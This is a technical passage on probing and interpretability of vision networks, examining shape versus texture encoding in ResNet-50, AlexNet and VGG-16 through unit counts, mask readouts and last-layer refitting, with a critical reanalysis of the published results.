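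Hewitt and Liang also show why the two baselines should be used together. A linear probe was almost as accurate on an untrained network (96.3%) as on ELMo's second layer (96.6%), but its selectivity was 20.6 on the untrained network and 31.4 on ELMo. The probe on the untrained network had relied more on recognizing words. Accuracy alone would suggest that training taught ELMo's second layer nothing about parts of speech. An untrained AlexNet could similarly match a trained one on shape by preserving outlines exactly where they were in the photograph. The same concern applies to comparing layers, since ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% versus 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 versus 31.4).

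*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes control tasks because the best model for one is a pure memorizer, so the task looks little like the real one. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a method that scored 74.48% on random tags, which made it look like the least selective method even though other tests in the paper pointed the opposite way. The paper attributes this to the assumption that random labels can't be recovered from the activations themselves. Images raise the same problem, because a layer can encode both the category "bicycle" and the details of each bicycle, and then selectivity will be low even though the layer encodes shape well. *Understanding AI from the Inside* therefore treats low selectivity as inconclusive. Scoring the readout only on unseen photographs, as suggested earlier, is a more direct test.

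### A pixel baseline

Fitting the readout directly to the pixels shows how accurate it can be without a network. A 224 × 224 color image has 150,528 pixel values, about 210 for each of the 716 training images, so the penalty needs to be tuned as carefully here as for any layer. The difference in accuracy between pixels and an untrained network then shows what the architecture contributes, and the difference between the untrained and trained networks shows what training adds.

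On cue-conflict images this baseline could be high, because the readout can match familiar outlines by their position, as it may do in AlexNet's early layers. The baseline should be much lower on Trifeature, where the program moves and rotates the shapes.

The 99% error that Alain and Bengio found for raw pixels is a poor guide to this, because they first averaged each channel over all positions, which apparently reduced the input image to its average red, green and blue values. No probe could identify 1,000 classes from those three numbers. However, a probe trained on them to predict the texture labels of cue-conflict images would show how much of a texture readout's accuracy could come from color alone.

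## Reading out outlines and counting shape units, after ordinary and stylized training

Label readouts don't show how much of a bicycle's outline a layer keeps. *Shape or Texture* measures what fraction of an object's outline can be recovered from a network's activations. It defines shape as the object's silhouette, the set of pixels the object covers, whatever its class. This definition excludes the edge of a car door, which Geirhos and colleagues counted as part of a car's shape.

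The researchers compared three ResNet-50s. One was trained on ImageNet, one on Stylized-ImageNet (ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings), and one on both sets and then on ImageNet alone. For each network, they estimated how many units encode shape and how many encode texture, and fitted small readouts that draw the object's outline.

### Stylized PASCAL VOC

PASCAL VOC 2012 is a collection of photographs in which annotators labeled each object pixel with one of 20 classes. The researchers kept the photographs that contain a single object. They picked five textures at random from the Describable Textures Dataset and repainted every photograph in each texture with the style-transfer method used to make Stylized-ImageNet. *Connecting metrics for shape-texture knowledge in computer vision* (2023) reuses the set and gives its size as 21,845 images, made from 4,369 photographs.

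These images come in two kinds of pairs. A *shape pair* shows one photograph in two different textures, and a *texture pair* shows two photographs, of objects from different categories, in the same texture.

The images in a shape pair share more than a silhouette, because the repainting also preserves the inner contours, the object's position and the edges in the background. A year later, in *Maximizing Mutual Shape Information* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2022), several of the same researchers acknowledged the general problem that if two images share color as well as shape, a measure of what they share will capture both. The "shape" in the unit counts is therefore broader than the silhouette the researchers use to define it.

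### From correlations to unit counts

Take one unit and record its activation on both images of many shape pairs. If the unit responds to the photograph regardless of texture, the two activations rise and fall together, and their correlation $\rho$ is close to 1. Mutual information measures how many bits one activation reveals about the other. If each activation has a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, then

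$$\text{MI} \ge -\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1 - \rho^2)$$

A correlation of 0.6 implies at least $-\tfrac12 \log_2 0.64 \approx 0.32$ bits, and a correlation of 0.9 at least 1.20 bits. The bound is exact when the two activations are jointly Gaussian. ReLU activations are never negative, so the Gaussian assumption is rough. The researchers argue that the resulting errors should mostly cancel in comparisons of shape with texture.

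The bound motivates the use of correlations, but the count itself uses the correlations directly. The formula comes from Esser, Rombach and Ommer (2020), in *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations*. For a layer with $N$ units, one adds up the units' correlations over shape pairs to get a shape score $s_{\text{shape}}$, does the same with texture pairs, and adds a fixed baseline score $s_0$ for everything else, the "residual". A softmax turns the scores into numbers of units:

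$$N_{\text{shape}} = N \cdot \frac{e^{s_{\text{shape}}}}{e^{s_{\text{shape}}} + e^{s_{\text{texture}}} + e^{s_0}}$$

As published, the scores are sums and the baseline equals $N$, which can't produce the reported counts. With 2,048 units and an average texture correlation of 0.6, the texture score would be about 1,229 against a baseline of 2,048, and the texture share would be about $e^{-819}$, effectively zero. The researchers must have rescaled the scores. *A Deeper Dive Into What Deep Spatiotemporal Networks Encode* (Kowal, Siam and colleagues, 2022), a study of video networks by some of the same people, gives the baseline as 1, which is its value if each score is an average correlation.

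On that reading, the published counts for ImageNet training imply scores of about −0.06 for shape and 0.62 for texture. The softmax then works out as follows:

$$\frac{e^{-0.06}}{e^{-0.06} + e^{0.62} + e^{1}} = \frac{0.94}{0.94 + 1.86 + 2.72} \approx 17\%$$

Seventeen percent of 2,048 is about 349 units, the number that the researchers report.

### Counts after ordinary and stylized training

These are the counts for the last stage of ResNet-50, which has 2,048 units:

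| Training images | Shape units | Texture units | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 349 | 692 | 1,007 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 536 | 477 | 1,035 |
| Both, then ImageNet | 376 | 640 | 1,032 |

After ImageNet training, texture gets about twice as many units as shape. After stylized training, shape gets slightly more than texture.

The researchers also ran the count on networks for which they could predict how much shape information was accessible. BagNets, which use only small patches, had 276 to 284 shape units and 825 to 841 texture units. Deeper networks had slightly more shape units than ResNet-50, with 365 for ResNet-101 and 371 for ResNet-152. Network dissection, which counts units whose activation maps overlap with annotated textures, materials and colors, provides a partial outside check on the texture counts. Its totals differ, but it also gives more texture units for the BagNets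 than for ResNet-50. It can't check the shape counts because its image set has no shape labels.

The differences between training sets are concentrated in the later layers. In the next table, each cell gives the shape share followed by the texture share, with ResNet-50's layers grouped into five stages:

| Stage | ImageNet | Stylized | Both, then ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% / 42.2% | 12.5% / 42.2% | 12.5% / 42.2% |
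| 2 | 14.1% / 40.2% | 14.1% / 40.6% | 14.1% / 40.6% |
| 3 | 14.6% / 39.5% | 14.8% / 39.5% | 14.8% / 39.5% |
| 4 | 15.3% / 37.9% | 17.7% / 34.7% | 17.7% / 34.8% |
| 5 | 17.0% / 33.8% | 26.2% / 23.3% | 18.4% / 31.2% |

The first three stages hardly differ between the networks. That is less surprising when stylized training starts from ImageNet weights, as it did for Geirhos and colleagues' network. But the researchers also trained ResNet-50s from scratch on each image set and repeated the count at 18 points during training. The shape share grew and the texture share shrank on both sets. The last stage's shape share grew faster and further on stylized images, so the effect doesn't depend on starting from ImageNet weights.

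In AlexNet, the counts agree with Hermann and colleagues' label readouts. After ImageNet training, the shape share falls from 21.7% at pool3 to 18.8% at fc6 and 18.0% at fc7, while the texture share rises from 23.8% to 30.6%. After stylized training, the shape share hardly changes across these layers (25.4%, 24.5% and 26.0%). Because the architecture is the same in both cases, the fall in shape share after the convolutional layers is at least partly due to the training data.

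VGG-16 shows a similar shift. Of the 4,096 units before its final classifier, stylized training raised the shape count from 710 to 1,090 and lowered the texture count from 1,321 to 879. (The appendix table gives different ImageNet percentages for VGG-16, 15.3% and 37.9%, which are identical to those for ResNet-50's fourth stage. It also lists stage 2 percentages as ResNet-50's final ones. Both look like copying errors.)

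### Why a count of 349 doesn't mean 349 shape units

The formula computes two scores for the whole layer and divides 2,048 units in proportion to the scores' exponentials, without testing whether any individual unit encodes shape. It therefore assigns some shape units to every layer, even one that encodes no shape.

Suppose that a layer's activations were pure noise, unrelated to the image. Both scores would be 0, and with a baseline of 1 the shape share would be

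$$\frac{1}{1 + 1 + 2.72} \approx 21\%$$

That is 434 shape units, more than the 349 of the network trained on ImageNet.

A layer that responds only to texture gets a lower share, for a reason that has to do with the image set. The two images in a shape pair always have different textures, and there are only five textures. When one image has a texture that strongly activates a unit, its partner must have one of the other four, so the two activations are negatively correlated. For two draws without replacement from five values, the correlation is $-1/(5-1) = -0.25$. With a texture score of 1 and a shape score of −0.25, the formula gives

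$$\frac{e^{-0.25}}{e^{-0.25} + e^{1} + e^{1}} = \frac{0.78}{6.22} \approx 12.5\%$$

A layer that encodes no shape at all would get a shape share of 12.5%, exactly what the researchers report for ResNet-50's first stage and interpret as a moderate amount of shape in the early layers. This calculation relies on the inferred baseline and on evenly sampled pairs, and it gives a texture share of 43.7%, compared with the reported 42.2%. Still, I put no weight on the claim that 12.5% of the first stage's units encode shape.

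Comparisons between networks at the same layer are more trustworthy because they use the same pairs and formula. The reconstruction suggests that the counts understate the effect of stylized training. It implies a shape score of −0.06 after ImageNet training and 0.34 after stylized training. After correcting for the negative correlation that texture produces, the share of an average unit's variance that follows the photograph rises from roughly 10% to 40%.

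In their study of video networks, Kowal and colleagues counted individual units instead of computing shares. Their two factors were *static* information (what a single frame shows) and *dynamic* information (what emerges over several frames). They computed each unit's correlation for both factors and applied a threshold of 0.5, so that a unit could encode one factor, both or neither. In SlowOnly, a network trained on videos of human actions, the softmax formula had assigned 21.4% of the last layer to dynamic information. The unit-by-unit count found no units specialized for dynamic information, only static units and units that encoded both factors. No one has published the same check for shape and texture in the ResNet-50s, but it would need only the correlations that the researchers had already computed.

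Esser and colleagues used the formula for a different purpose. Their network translates activations into separate blocks, one per concept, and they used the formula to decide how large to make each block. They also argue that hidden layers spread each concept over many units, so no individual unit has a meaning of its own. On that view, the ratio is useful, but "the number of units that encode shape" is a misleading name for it.

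The 2023 follow-up applied the formula to 624 ImageNet models. Shape shares ranged from 18% to 27% and texture shares from 21% to 32%. The two had a correlation of −0.91 and a slope of about −1. *Connecting metrics for shape-texture knowledge in computer vision* presents this as evidence that shape and texture compete for units. Some of the trade-off comes from the measure. The shares add up to a fixed total, so they can't all rise, and raising the texture score alone would lower the shape share by about 0.3 points for every point the texture share gained. The variance within a unit is also limited, because the part that depends on texture can't also depend on shape.

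The same study found a correlation of 0.66 between a model's shape bias and the ratio of its shape units to its shape and texture units combined, so the ratio accounts for about 44% of the variation in shape bias. This is decent evidence that the counts are relevant to the labels, particularly as the two measures use different images.

### Drawing the object from frozen activations

For the readouts, the researchers froze a network and trained one or three convolutional layers on top of it to label every pixel. An *object mask* readout separates the object from the background. A *class mask* readout also assigns each object pixel to one of the 20 classes.

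The one-layer readout is linear. At each grid position, it computes a weighted sum of the activations in a 3 × 3 neighborhood, using the same weights at every position. For ResNet-50's last stage, each neighborhood contains 9 × 2,048 = 18,432 activations. The three-layer readout is nonlinear if it has the usual ReLUs between its layers. Unlike the unit counts, both readouts work on the grid before average pooling, so they can use the arrangement of activations that pooling discards.

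The outline readouts also avoid a weakness of label readouts on cue-conflict images, because recognizing a familiar photograph does not help them. The researchers trained the readouts on one set of PASCAL VOC photographs and tested them on another.

The score is mean intersection over union, which is the number of pixels that both the prediction and the annotation assign to a class, divided by the number that at least one of them assigns to it, averaged over classes. A readout that labels everything as background scores much higher on object masks than on class masks. If objects fill a quarter of the pixels, it scores 75% on background and 0% on every other class, which averages to 37.5% for object masks and 75/21 ≈ 3.6% for class masks, counting background as a class in both.

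| ResNet-50 | One layer: object | One layer: class | Three layers: object | Three layers: class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 48.0 | 6.1 | 58.0 | 6.0 |
| Trained on ImageNet, frozen | 70.6 | 50.9 | 79.8 | 61.6 |
| Trained on masks together with the readout | 80.2 | 62.7 | 82.2 | 68.1 |

The frozen ImageNet network beats the untrained one on object masks by 22.6 points with a linear readout and 21.8 points with a three-layer readout, so ImageNet training adds information about where the object is. The margin is much larger on class masks, where the untrained network scores barely above the floor.

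The researchers conclude that an ImageNet network has almost all the shape information needed for the task, because the three-layer readout brings the frozen network within 2.4 points of one trained on masks. With the linear readout, the gap is 9.6 points. On an untrained network, the three-layer readout also scores 10 points higher than the linear one, so part of its success comes from its own computation.

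### Stage by stage

With one-layer readouts, the researchers then measured each stage of the ImageNet networks separately:

| Stage | ResNet-50: object | ResNet-50: class | ResNet-101: object | ResNet-101: class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.7 | 4.6 | 42.3 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 52.7 | 6.4 | 53.0 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 59.6 | 10.9 | 57.7 | 9.4 |
| 4 | 70.8 | 33.9 | 73.2 | 43.6 |
| 5 | 70.6 | 50.9 | 72.1 | 51.9 |
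| 2 to 5 together | 77.3 | 53.7 | 78.2 | 56.2 |

They describe the amount of shape information in the first three stages as surprising. The amount in the first stage, at least, is not surprising, because a linear readout of the trained network's first stage scores 44.7 on object masks, while a linear readout of an untrained ResNet-50 scores 48.0.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because the 48.0 baseline comes from the last stage of the untrained network, which has more channels and covers more of the image than the earlier stages. An untrained first stage might score lower than 44.7, and without its score we can't tell whether training improved the outlines in stage 1. The same doubt applies to the 52.7 of stage 2. Stage 3 is 11.6 points above the baseline, which is harder to explain by the difference between stages.

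Between stages 4 and 5 of ResNet-50, the object mask score stays level while the class mask score rises from 33.9 to 50.9. This is the clearest evidence in the study that an object's location can be read out at an earlier layer than its class.

Combining stages raised the object mask score to 77.3, from 70.6 for stage 5 alone. The researchers take this to mean that early stages contain shape information that late ones have lost. A finer grid may also help the readout draw sharper boundaries, whether or not the early filters learned anything. Adding untrained early stages to a trained stage 5 would distinguish between these explanations.

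### How quickly the masks become readable

The researchers saved the ResNet-50 at intervals during ImageNet training and fitted a new readout to each version. After 10 of 90 epochs, the object mask score was 77.1, or 97.1% of its final 79.4. The class mask score was 52.9, or 88.2% of its final 60.0. They conclude that the network learns most shape information in the first few epochs, and that a larger part of the class information comes later.

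Both percentages include what the readout could do before any training. The final scores are close to those of the three-layer readouts, so the untrained baselines are probably 58.0 and 6.0. Subtracting them gives the share of the *improvement* that had occurred by epoch 10:

$$\text{object: } \frac{77.1 - 58.0}{79.4 - 58.0} \approx 89\% \qquad \text{class: } \frac{52.9 - 6.0}{60.0 - 6.0} \approx 87\%$$

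Early learning holds up, but the difference between object and class masks nearly vanishes.

### Ordinary photographs against stylized ones

Stylized training gives ResNet-50 more shape units, so one might expect better outlines from it. On ordinary photographs they are worse. On stylized photographs, the ranking reverses:

| Training images | Ordinary: object | Ordinary: class | Stylized: object | Stylized: class |
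|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 79.8 | 61.6 | 45.7 | 8.5 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 76.4 | 53.7 | 60.3 | 26.4 |
| Both, then ImageNet | 77.8 | 58.0 | 44.5 | 9.0 |

A readout doesn't strictly need shape to produce an object mask on an ordinary photograph. It can separate a cat from a lawn by marking where the fur is. Style transfer covers both cat and lawn with the same pattern, leaving mostly contours. The ImageNet network's fall from 79.8 to 45.7 fits the idea that its masks depended on texture, and the stylized network's smaller fall suggests that its activations mark objects with less dependence on texture.

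Two features of the experiment may exaggerate the gap. The researchers seem to have fitted the readouts to ordinary photographs and tested them on stylized ones without refitting. The ImageNet network's activations may still contain the outline of a stylized cat in a form that these readouts never learned to use. The same style-transfer method also produced the stylized network's training images and the test images. This overlap, which Geirhos and colleagues had avoided, may favor the stylized network. Fitting new readouts to photographs stylized with a different method would better test what each network encodes.

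The researchers also subtract the class mask score from the object mask score to estimate how much shape information a network encodes without encoding the class. On stylized photographs, the difference is 33.9 points for the stylized network. But it is 41.9 points for an untrained ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs with a linear readout, because even an untrained network scores much higher on object masks than on class masks. The difference is therefore a poor measure, although the comparison of stages 4 and 5 supports the researchers' conclusion.

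In their talk on *Shape or Texture*, the researchers concluded that shape-biased models "do not encode global object shape". Their example is a stylized bird that the network trained on stylized images labels correctly, although a linear readout recovers only part of its silhouette. The example is a fair objection to saying that the network learned whole shapes, since it evidently doesn't need the full outline to find the class. But the general claim is too strong, because the same network's object masks score 76.4 on ordinary photographs, and its low score on stylized ones has the other possible causes just described.

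### Keeping or removing shape and texture units

To connect the two methods, the researchers ranked the units of the last stage by mutual information, once over shape pairs and once over texture pairs. They then trained new mask readouts on only the top few percent of units from one ranking.

For the ImageNet network, the top texture units gave better masks than the top shape units, while for the stylized network the top shape units did better. The researchers conclude that the stylized network relies more on its shape units. But the result concerns what the new readouts could use, since the network's own classifier was not involved. It also complicates the names "shape" and "texture", because the ImageNet network's texture units were better for drawing outlines on ordinary photographs, as one would expect if a readout can find a cat by its fur.

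A second experiment removed units from networks whose readouts were already trained, by setting those units to zero. These are the scores after removing the top 300 of each kind:

| Units removed | ImageNet: object | ImageNet: class | Stylized: object | Stylized: class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.6 | 50.9 | 76.4 | 53.7 |
| 300 shape | 61.6 | 38.0 | 58.6 | 25.8 |
| 300 texture | 66.3 | 37.6 | 55.0 | 27.9 |
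| 300 residual | 62.9 | 40.0 | 62.3 | 30.1 |

The stylized network's scores drop much more than the ImageNet network's when shape units are removed, and the researchers treat this as further support. But its scores also drop much more when texture or residual units are removed. With 100 units removed, its class mask score is 37.1 without the shape units and 37.3 without the residual ones. On object masks, removing 300 texture units hurts the stylized network more than removing 300 shape units, while the reverse is true for the ImageNet network. Both results go against the hypothesis.

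The two networks also seem to have had different readouts. The starting scores of 70.6 and 50.9 match the one-layer readout on the ImageNet network, while 76.4 and 53.7 match the three-layer readout on the stylized one. Islam and colleagues later fitted one-layer class mask readouts to both and got 49.6 for the ImageNet network and 40.0 for the stylized one. Deleting 300 inputs may simply lower a three-layer readout's score more than a one-layer readout's. The removal experiment is therefore weak evidence about reliance on shape, and the keep-only experiment is better evidence.

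### Whether the change lasts, and whether more shape units give better outlines

Geirhos and colleagues' most accurate network was trained on both image sets and then again on ImageNet. The 2022 paper reports measurements from before and after this retraining. Shape bias fell from 39.3% to 22.9% and shape share from 23.7% to 18.4%, close to the 21.8% and 17.0% of a network that had never seen a stylized image. The retrained network's masks on stylized photographs are also no better than an ordinary network's. Further ordinary training removes most of what stylized training adds to the last stage.

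To get a stronger effect, Islam and colleagues trained networks to maximize the mutual information between the activations for two stylized versions of the same photograph. In ResNet-50 trained on stylized images, this raised the shape share from 26.2% to 36.0%, a gain of about 200 units. That gain was to be expected, since the training optimized almost the same quantity that the unit count measures. The shape bias rose much less, from 79.8% to 83.1%. The linear class mask score on ordinary photographs, a more independent measure than the unit count, rose only from 40.0 to 40.8.

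Shape bias has a similar problem. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) removed the texture from the background of cue-conflict images and left it on the object. This raised the shape bias of ordinary networks about as much as stylized training would have, although their weights, and so whatever shape information they encode, had not changed.

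## Finding whether the bias lies in the features or in the final classifier

A readout on ResNet-50's last convolutional layer can identify the shape in about two-thirds of cue-conflict images, but the network's own label matches the shape in only 15.7% of them. The final classifier may give too little weight to the shape information in the activations it receives (the *features*). Alternatively, the features may contain shape in such a faint or tangled form that no classifier trained on object labels would use it much. Researchers can partly separate these explanations by freezing the features and training a new classifier on them.

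### A two-dimensional example

A layer can encode shape perfectly while shape has almost no influence on the label. Suppose a layer has only two activations. The first is +1 for a cat shape and −1 for an elephant shape. The second is +3 for cat fur and −3 for elephant skin. In ordinary photographs the two have the same sign, so a cat gives (1, 3) and an elephant gives (−1, −3). The classifier multiplies the activations by weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, adds the products, and outputs "cat" if the sum is positive.

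Many weights classify these photographs correctly, including (1, 0), which uses only shape, and (0, 1/3), which uses only texture. Training tends to favor small weights, so take the smallest ones that give every cat a score of at least 1 and every elephant a score of at most −1:

$$\min\; w_1^2 + w_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad w_1 + 3w_2 \ge 1$$

The solution is (0.1, 0.3). Its squared size is 0.1, compared with 0.11 for texture alone and 1 for shape alone. A cat with elephant skin has activations (1, −3) and scores

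$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-3) = -0.8$$

so the classifier answers "elephant". Texture contributes nine times as much as shape, because its activation is three times as large and its weight is too.

The conflict image is at distance 2 from the elephant photograph and 6 from the cat photograph, so its nearest neighbor is also an elephant. Yet a readout fitted to the shape labels of conflict images would learn the weights (1, 0) and make no mistakes, so shape decodability is 100% even though shape bias is 0%.

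Texture could also dominate by occupying more activations. If the layer has one shape activation and nine texture activations, each ±1, the smallest-norm classifier gives all ten a weight of 0.1, and the conflict image again scores 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8.

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, derive the general rule. If the activations have variance $\lambda_k$ along direction $k$, and $v_k$ measures how strongly the classifier's score depends on that direction, then the squared size of the weights is

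$$\sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}$$

A classifier with small weights relies on directions with large variance. *Whitening* removes this preference by rescaling the activations so that every direction has the same variance. Holstege and colleagues tested it on simulated data in which one feature always indicated the label and another, five times as large, indicated it 90% of the time. Logistic regression relied much less on the larger feature when trained on whitened data. For this simulation, their formula for the whitened classifier gives the reliable feature a typical contribution of about 0.97 to the score and the larger one about 0.02.

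Whitening wouldn't help in the two-activation example, because shape and texture always match in its training photographs. The activations therefore vary only along the direction (1, 3), and rescaling one direction leaves the classifier unchanged. A single training image of a cat with elephant skin, labeled "cat", would change the smallest-norm solution to (1, 0). With thousands of activations, though, a classifier can keep using texture for most images and fit the exceptions with activations that contain only noise, as happened in the simulation.

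A real classifier may not have the smallest possible weights. Gradient descent on logistic regression approaches that solution when some weights separate the classes perfectly, but Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* that it does so extremely slowly on the features of trained networks. Slow convergence doesn't affect the two-activation example, where both training photographs push the weights in the direction (1, 3) at every step, so gradient descent from zero keeps them in a ratio of 1 to 3.

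### Refitting the classifier on ordinary photographs

Hermann and colleagues froze the convolutional layers of an AlexNet and retrained its three fully connected layers from scratch on ImageNet. Top-1 accuracy stayed at 57.0%, and shape bias went from 30.6% to 29.9%. A linear classifier on pool3 had a shape bias of 33.2%, so replacing the three layers with one also made little difference.

The two-activation example predicts this. The new classifier received the same features and the same photographs, in which texture still predicted the class, so training did not push it to weight the cues differently. The result rules out the explanation that AlexNet's texture bias is an accident of training the fully connected layers together with the convolutional ones. But it can't show whether the features would support labeling by shape, because the refit did not reward using shape.

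The refit also hints at how cropping affects the bias. The AlexNet was originally trained on the standard random crops, while the refit used crops that covered most of the photograph. If small crops reduced shape bias mainly through the fully connected layers, the refit should have raised it, but it did not. Training a whole AlexNet on central crops did raise the shape bias, from 28.2% to 37.5%. So cropping probably acts mostly through the convolutional layers, although the two experiments used different code and crops.

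Hermann and colleagues also fitted classifiers to the frozen features of ResNet-50s that had learned from different tasks. All of the classifiers trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs and labels:

| How the ResNet-50 learned its features | Shape match | Texture match | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching altered copies of a photograph (Exemplar) | 7.5% | 44.7% | 14.4% | 41.8% |
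| ImageNet labels | 13.5% | 48.2% | 21.9% | 75.8% |
| Predicting how far a photograph was rotated | 14.2% | 29.8% | 32.3% | 44.4% |
| Matching copies with stronger color changes and blur (SimCLR) | 17.3% | 29.4% | 37.0% | 69.2% |

The classifiers had the same form and the same training images, so the 23-point range in shape bias must come mostly from the features. Shape match varied much less, from 7.5% to 17.3%. All of these networks remained texture-biased, as would be expected if training on ordinary photographs biases any classifier toward texture and the features determine how strongly.

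### What the nearest neighbors share

Hermann and colleagues' vote among each cue-conflict image's five nearest neighbors tests the features without training a classifier. These are the percentages of images for which each kind of neighbor won:

| Network and layer | Shape only | Texture only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, pool3 | 10.2% | 12.6% | 1.4% | 75.8% |
| ResNet-50 v2, penultimate layer | 4.3% | 60.5% | 2.2% | 33.0% |

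In ResNet-50, the images closest to a knife with elephant skin are usually other things with elephant skin. The 4.3% for shape is small but above chance. If the neighbors were random, only about one in 20 would share just the shape category, and shape would win well under 1% of the votes. So shape has a small effect on the distances, and texture has a very large one.

Neighbor votes predict shape bias poorly. An AlexNet trained on ImageNet labels and one trained on the Exemplar task have almost identical shape biases, 29.8% and 29.9%, but texture received 12.6% of the votes in the first and 30.6% in the second. The vote weights all activations equally, whereas training a classifier weights them differently.

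The test images also affect the measured bias. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (Tartaglini and colleagues, 2022) describes the experiment with fading background textures. Its test is modeled on studies of young children and doesn't rely on a network's ImageNet classes. Every network preferred shape once the background texture had no influence, and trained networks chose shape more often than untrained ones. Some of the 60.5% may therefore reflect how much of the frame the texture covers in cue-conflict images.

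### Refitting the last layer on stylized photographs

Refitting the final classifier shows whether the features support labeling by shape only if it uses images in which texture doesn't predict the class. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) freeze a trained network, discard its final classifier and train a new one on data without the misleading correlation, a method they call *deep feature reweighting*.

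The first test of refitting the last layer used Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In the standard training set, 95% of the birds appear on the matching background. An ordinary ResNet-50 classified 98.1% of birds correctly on average but only 74.9% in the worst combination of bird and background. Refitting its last layer on roughly 500 images with balanced backgrounds raised the worst case to 92.9% and lowered the average to 94.2%.

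The network had evidently already learned bird features. When the training backgrounds always matched the birds, its worst-case accuracy was 38.4%, but this rose to 94% when the same birds were shown against plain gray. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the network's scores for a whole image were close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone, as they would be in the two-activation example. These networks started from ImageNet weights, though, so they may have learned bird features before seeing any Waterbirds images.

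Texture is a harder test. Kirichenko and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, recorded its post-pool activations for the 1.2 million stylized photographs, and trained a new 1,000-class final layer on those activations. They trained a second final layer on the ordinary and stylized photographs together. For comparison, they evaluated networks in which Geirhos and colleagues had trained every layer on stylized images. The last column gives accuracy on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet objects.

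| | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-R accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ResNet-50 | 21.4% | 76.0% | 23.8% |
| Last layer refitted, stylized | 34.0% | 65.1% | 24.6% |
| Last layer refitted, both | 30.6% | 74.5% | 27.2% |
| Whole network trained, stylized | 81.4% | 60.3% | 26.9% |
| Whole network trained, both | 34.7% | 74.6% | 27.6% |

Refitting only the last layer on stylized images raised the shape bias by 12.6 points, about a fifth of the 60-point gain from training the whole network on them. In the two-activation example, refitting the last layer on images with random textures would give the weights (1, 0) and remove the texture bias completely. In ResNet-50, by contrast, the post-pool features contain some shape information that a different final layer can use, but most of the shift toward shape required changing the layers below.

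Kirichenko and colleagues call the 81.4% network "trained from scratch", but it started from ImageNet weights. This makes the comparison cleaner, because the main difference is which layers could change during training on the stylized images.

On the mixed set, refitting only the final classifier produced 69% of the shift in shape bias that training the whole network did (9.2 of 13.3 points) and nearly matched it on both accuracy measures. This is limited evidence for the frozen features, because training the whole network only raised shape bias to 34.7%. Half of the mixed images still had their ordinary textures, so neither procedure strongly discouraged relying on texture.

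A vision transformer gave a similar but smaller result. After a refit on both sets, its shape bias rose from 36% to 39.9% and its ImageNet accuracy from 79.2% to 79.7%.

Even the gain in shape bias from 21.4% to 34.0% is ambiguous. A ResNet-50 with a shape match of 13.5% would reach a shape bias of 34% if its texture match fell from 48.2% to 26.2%. Kirichenko and colleagues report shape bias in their main results without the two match rates, so the refit may have made the classifier rely less on texture without making it any better at recognizing shape. The drop in ImageNet accuracy to 65.1% makes this more plausible.

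### Does the final layer hide shape in Shape-ResNet-50?

Geirhos and colleagues' most accurate network, Shape-ResNet-50, was trained on both image sets and then on ImageNet again. Its shape bias was 20.5% in Kirichenko and colleagues' evaluation, slightly below the original ResNet-50's 21.4%. But it did better than the original on ordinary photographs, ImageNet-R and corrupted images, and Geirhos and colleagues found that its features worked better for detecting objects. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that its features represent shape well but its last layer gives more weight to texture.

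Islam and colleagues' unit counts suggest the opposite, because the second round of ordinary training removed most of the shape units that stylized training had added to the last stage. The features therefore seem to have drifted back toward texture, and the network's better accuracy may have another cause. Refitting the last layer of Shape-ResNet-50 on stylized images would test this directly. If its features encode more usable shape than the original network's, refitting should raise its shape match more than it raised the original's.

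### Reasons the refit might understate the features

The refit on stylized images gives a lower limit on what the frozen features can do, for several reasons.

The stylized images were made from photographs the network had trained on. On Waterbirds and on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, Kirichenko and colleagues found that refitting the final classifier on the network's training images worked less well than refitting it on new ones. Worst-case accuracy on CelebA was 80.7% with training images and 88.3% with new images. A network's activations differ between images it trained on and new images, so the new classifier learns from features unlike those it will get at test time. Stylizing the photographs probably reduces this problem but may not remove it.

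The refit also standardized each activation to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This puts individual activations on the same scale, but texture can still dominate when many correlated activations encode it, as in the example with nine texture activations. Repeating the refit on whitened activations would correct for this and show how much of the remaining texture bias comes from the scale of the texture features.

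A third limit is the choice of layer, since shape is harder to read out after average pooling than before it. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (Uselis and Oh, 2025) compared classifiers on earlier layers with classifiers on the last one. With both fitted to CelebA's training images without rebalancing, worst-case accuracy was 82.0% for the best earlier layer and 56.0% for the last. On cue-conflict images and silhouettes, using an earlier layer gained only about 2 points on average. Similarly, Hermann and colleagues' linear classifier on pool3 hardly raised AlexNet's shape match. Neither experiment fitted its classifiers to stylized images, so neither shows how well an earlier layer would work when texture is uninformative.

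Any improvement from refitting the last layer comes mostly from the images used to refit it, rather than from replacing the old classifier. Hill and colleagues found that refitting helps mainly when the new data are better balanced than the original training data. When the balance was the same, the refitted classifier did no better than the original. Refitting AlexNet's classifier on ImageNet likewise left its shape bias unchanged.

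### How to run the test

1. Freeze the network and store the activations that its final classifier receives, for ordinary photographs and for stylized versions of them. If possible, use photographs that the network didn't train on. For a published ImageNet network, that leaves the validation set, with 50 photographs per class, which is thin for fitting about two million weights.
2. Fit a new final layer to the ordinary photographs. This control should reproduce the original accuracy and shape bias. If it doesn't, compare later results with this classifier instead of the original one.
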